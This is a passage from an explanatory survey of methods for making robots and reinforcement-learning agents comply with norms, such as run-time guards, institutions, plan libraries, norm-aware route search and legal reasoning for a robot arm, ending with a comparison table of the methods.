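The supervisor's logic also can't handle norms about time, such as deadlines, as Neufeld acknowledges. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a different method of learning from penalties that covers both these norms and exceptions. In *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026), a module for a simulated taxi driver explains why the norms allow one action and rule out the others.

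### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

A supervisor can look further ahead without retraining the agent. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues study guards, which are functions that restrict an agent's possible actions based on what has happened so far. They investigate which norms a guard can enforce if it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. They find that there are some norms no guard can enforce, even with unlimited computing power to reason about the future.

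How far ahead a guard needs to look depends on how early the robot has to act. Suppose the hospital robot must disinfect its wheels within 10 steps of leaving an isolation room, and a disinfection point is never more than 4 steps away. A guard that looks 4 steps ahead is enough if nothing blocks the way, and it lets the robot do other things until it has to set off. But if the nearest point can be 7 steps away, the same guard may detect the danger with only 4 steps left, too late for the robot to reach the point in time.

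Looking ahead can take a lot of computation. With 6 actions, there are 7,776 sequences of five steps and about 60 million of ten. But many sequences pass through the same states. The hospital's task model has only 6,000 combinations of state and action, so a program that stores its results could check every combination once in under 7 seconds, at 1.1 milliseconds each. Norms that depend on past events, like the one about disinfection, increase the number of combinations, just as they enlarge an MDP.

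### Loading the norms of one institution

People often learn norms in groups that belong to a role. A goalkeeper may handle the ball in the penalty area, for example, but other players may not. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, use this idea to organise a robot's norms. They define an institution as a set of roles, actions, artefacts (the objects involved) and norms. In their notation, the norm that customers pay before a waiter serves them is

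before((customer, pays, money), (waiter, serves, food))

The institution doesn't mention any particular robot, person or object. A separate part, called the grounding, assigns its roles to people and robots, and links its actions and artefacts to real behaviours and things. For example, the grounding for children playing football in a meadow might link the goalposts to two trees. Robots at a tournament could use the same institution with a different grounding.

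This design is mainly meant to let robots reuse norms in different settings, but it could also reduce computation. Suppose a hospital divides its 20 norms equally among four institutions: deliveries, meals, cleaning and guiding visitors. If every norm needs a two-valued memory, each institution's model has at most 1,000 × 2⁵ = 32,000 states. The four models together have at most 128,000 states, compared with 1.05 billion in the full normative MDP.

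An institution also covers a whole activity, not just the robot's current position. A robot making a delivery from the pharmacy to the bedside would plan with all the delivery norms, including those for places it has not reached yet. It would therefore avoid the loops that can occur when a robot switches between small modules on the way.

Conflicts between institutions are harder to handle. Tomic and colleagues allow each agent only one role in an institution's grounding. If a fire alarm sounds during a delivery, the hospital robot has to help with the evacuation and keep its medicines locked away. A robot that swapped its courier norms for those of an evacuation helper could leave the medicines in a public corridor. The hospital would have to include the norm about medicines in both institutions or create a combined role.

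### Choosing among ready-made plans

Some robots choose plans from a library instead of making a new one for each task. In 2009, Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck described a way of adding norms to such agents. An agent stops using plans that would violate a prohibition it has newly accepted, and creates a plan to fulfil each obligation it accepts.

Suppose the hospital robot has five plans for delivering medicine, each with 30 steps. Checking every step against 20 norms takes 3,000 tests, and doubling the number of norms doubles the number of tests. Unlike a one-step supervisor, the robot can reject a bad plan before starting it. But it may find that none of its five plans is acceptable, even though a sixth would have complied with every norm. It then needs help from an ordinary planner or a person.

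### Applying a norm during the search for a route

Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, include norms in the search itself. Their simulated robot patrols the edge of a warehouse and should avoid entering a cell occupied by a person. It plans its route with A*, a common search method that repeatedly extends the route with the lowest value of

cost so far + estimated remaining cost

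To apply the norm in this search, the robot can either add a penalty to the cost of entering someone's cell or treat the move as illegal and never consider it. In one example, walking round a person costs 4 and going straight through costs 2 plus the penalty, so the robot goes through if the penalty is 1 and round if it is 3. In a harder layout, it avoids people only if the penalty is greater than 8.

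Treating the move as illegal avoids having to choose a penalty, but a person standing in the only doorway would then leave the robot without a route. The robot has some flexibility in its patrol, because it has to cover only a set fraction of the edge within a time limit. Jones and Wray argue that when a norm and a task conflict, the agent needs to reason about its own goals, for example whether to shorten the patrol.

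This method checks norms only for the moves that the search considers, which may cover only a small part of the building. As in an MDP, a norm that depends on earlier events adds states, and their number can grow quickly. For the patrol, the search has to record which edge cells the robot has visited. With 20 edge cells, about a million records are possible, although A* may find a route after examining only a few of them.

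### Legal rules for a robot arm

A robot that handles objects has to predict the results of its actions. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* describes a planner that does this with a world model, a program that has learned to make such predictions from camera images. In the simulated test, a robot arm pushes a cube across a 3-by-3 grid to the opposite side. The planner builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three in a row, and predicts where each would leave the cube. A reasoner that uses defeasible deontic logic works out what the rules require, and the planner discards any push that would end in an illegal position. The robot then makes one push, and the planner plans again.

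The main rule of the 12 forbids moving the cube into the centre cell. A yellow sign means the robot must first move the cube to a yellow cell. If the cube gets there without having entered the centre, the sign turns green and the centre becomes legal. If it has already been in the centre, the sign turns red and the robot must stop. Another rule requires the robot to move the cube out of the centre if it got there illegally.

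The researchers compared three planners in 400 runs each. The last column counts the runs in which no part of the cube entered the centre:

| How the planner treats violations | Reached the goal | Kept out of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Adds a cost for each one | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discards illegal pushes | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The strict planner failed to reach the goal more often because an illegal push could turn the sign red, after which the robot had to stop. Most of its violations came from wrong predictions. It obeyed the rules in 93% of runs when it was given the cube's true positions, but in only 64.7% when it relied on the camera. Adding a safety margin around the predicted position raised compliance in the camera runs to 88.7%, and the robot also reached its goal more often.

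Errors also caused false alarms. In 68 of the 129 cases where the strict planner concluded that it had to move the cube out of the centre, the cube was not there. The results also depended on the definition of being "in" a cell. Counting only the cube's middle point, rather than its whole area, raised compliance with the centre rule from 65.5% to 94.8% in the same runs. An engineer has to choose between these definitions even if the law seems clear.

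The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push. The test had too few rules to show how the time would grow with a large rulebook, but reasoning could take 100 times as long and still be only a small part of the total. After the researchers added a rule during the runs, the cube was illegally in the centre in 152 cases, and the robot had moved it out by the next step in 114 of them.

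### Combining the methods

The hospital robot could plan with the norms selected for its route and let a supervisor check each action against the full norm set. The check would take only milliseconds and would include every exception, so it could catch a norm the selection had missed. If the supervisor rejected an action, the robot should add the missing norm and plan again, as it did with the trailer ban, because otherwise it might stand still like Pac-Man.

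Institutions can narrow the selection further. The robot could load the norms for deliveries and those that hold everywhere, then activate only the relevant ones. For norms about physical contact or distance, it could add a safety margin, as the robot arm did. None of these combinations helps if the robot doesn't detect that a nurse is washing a patient.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the robot examines | Look-ahead | Growth with the number of norms | What it can miss |
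|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full normative MDP | A stored policy that covers all norms | The whole task | Exponential if each norm has its own status | Facts that the model leaves out |
| Context activation with modules | The active norms and the policy for that group | The whole task, but only for the active norms | Polynomial for a fixed overlap order | Norms that become active later |
| Run-time supervisor | Each possible next action, against all norms | One step | In proportion | Dead ends and later violations |
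| Training with a supervisor | Learned values for each action | Long-term | In proportion for each check; exponential in the number of facts if prepared in advance | Violations that the agent hasn't learned to avoid |
| Bounded look-ahead | Possible sequences of actions | A fixed number of steps | In proportion for each sequence, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially with their length | Problems that the robot must act on earlier |
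| Institutions | The norms of the current role and activity | The whole activity | Depends on the largest institution | Norms from other roles and activities |
| Ready-made plans | Each stored plan, against all norms | To the end of the plan | In proportion | Acceptable plans that are not in the library |
| Norms in route search | Each move that the search considers | To the goal | In proportion for norms without a memory | People who move after the robot has planned |
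| Legal rules with a world model | The predicted result of each possible push | Up to three pushes in the test | Not measured; the test used 12 rules | Violations that the model predicts wrongly |
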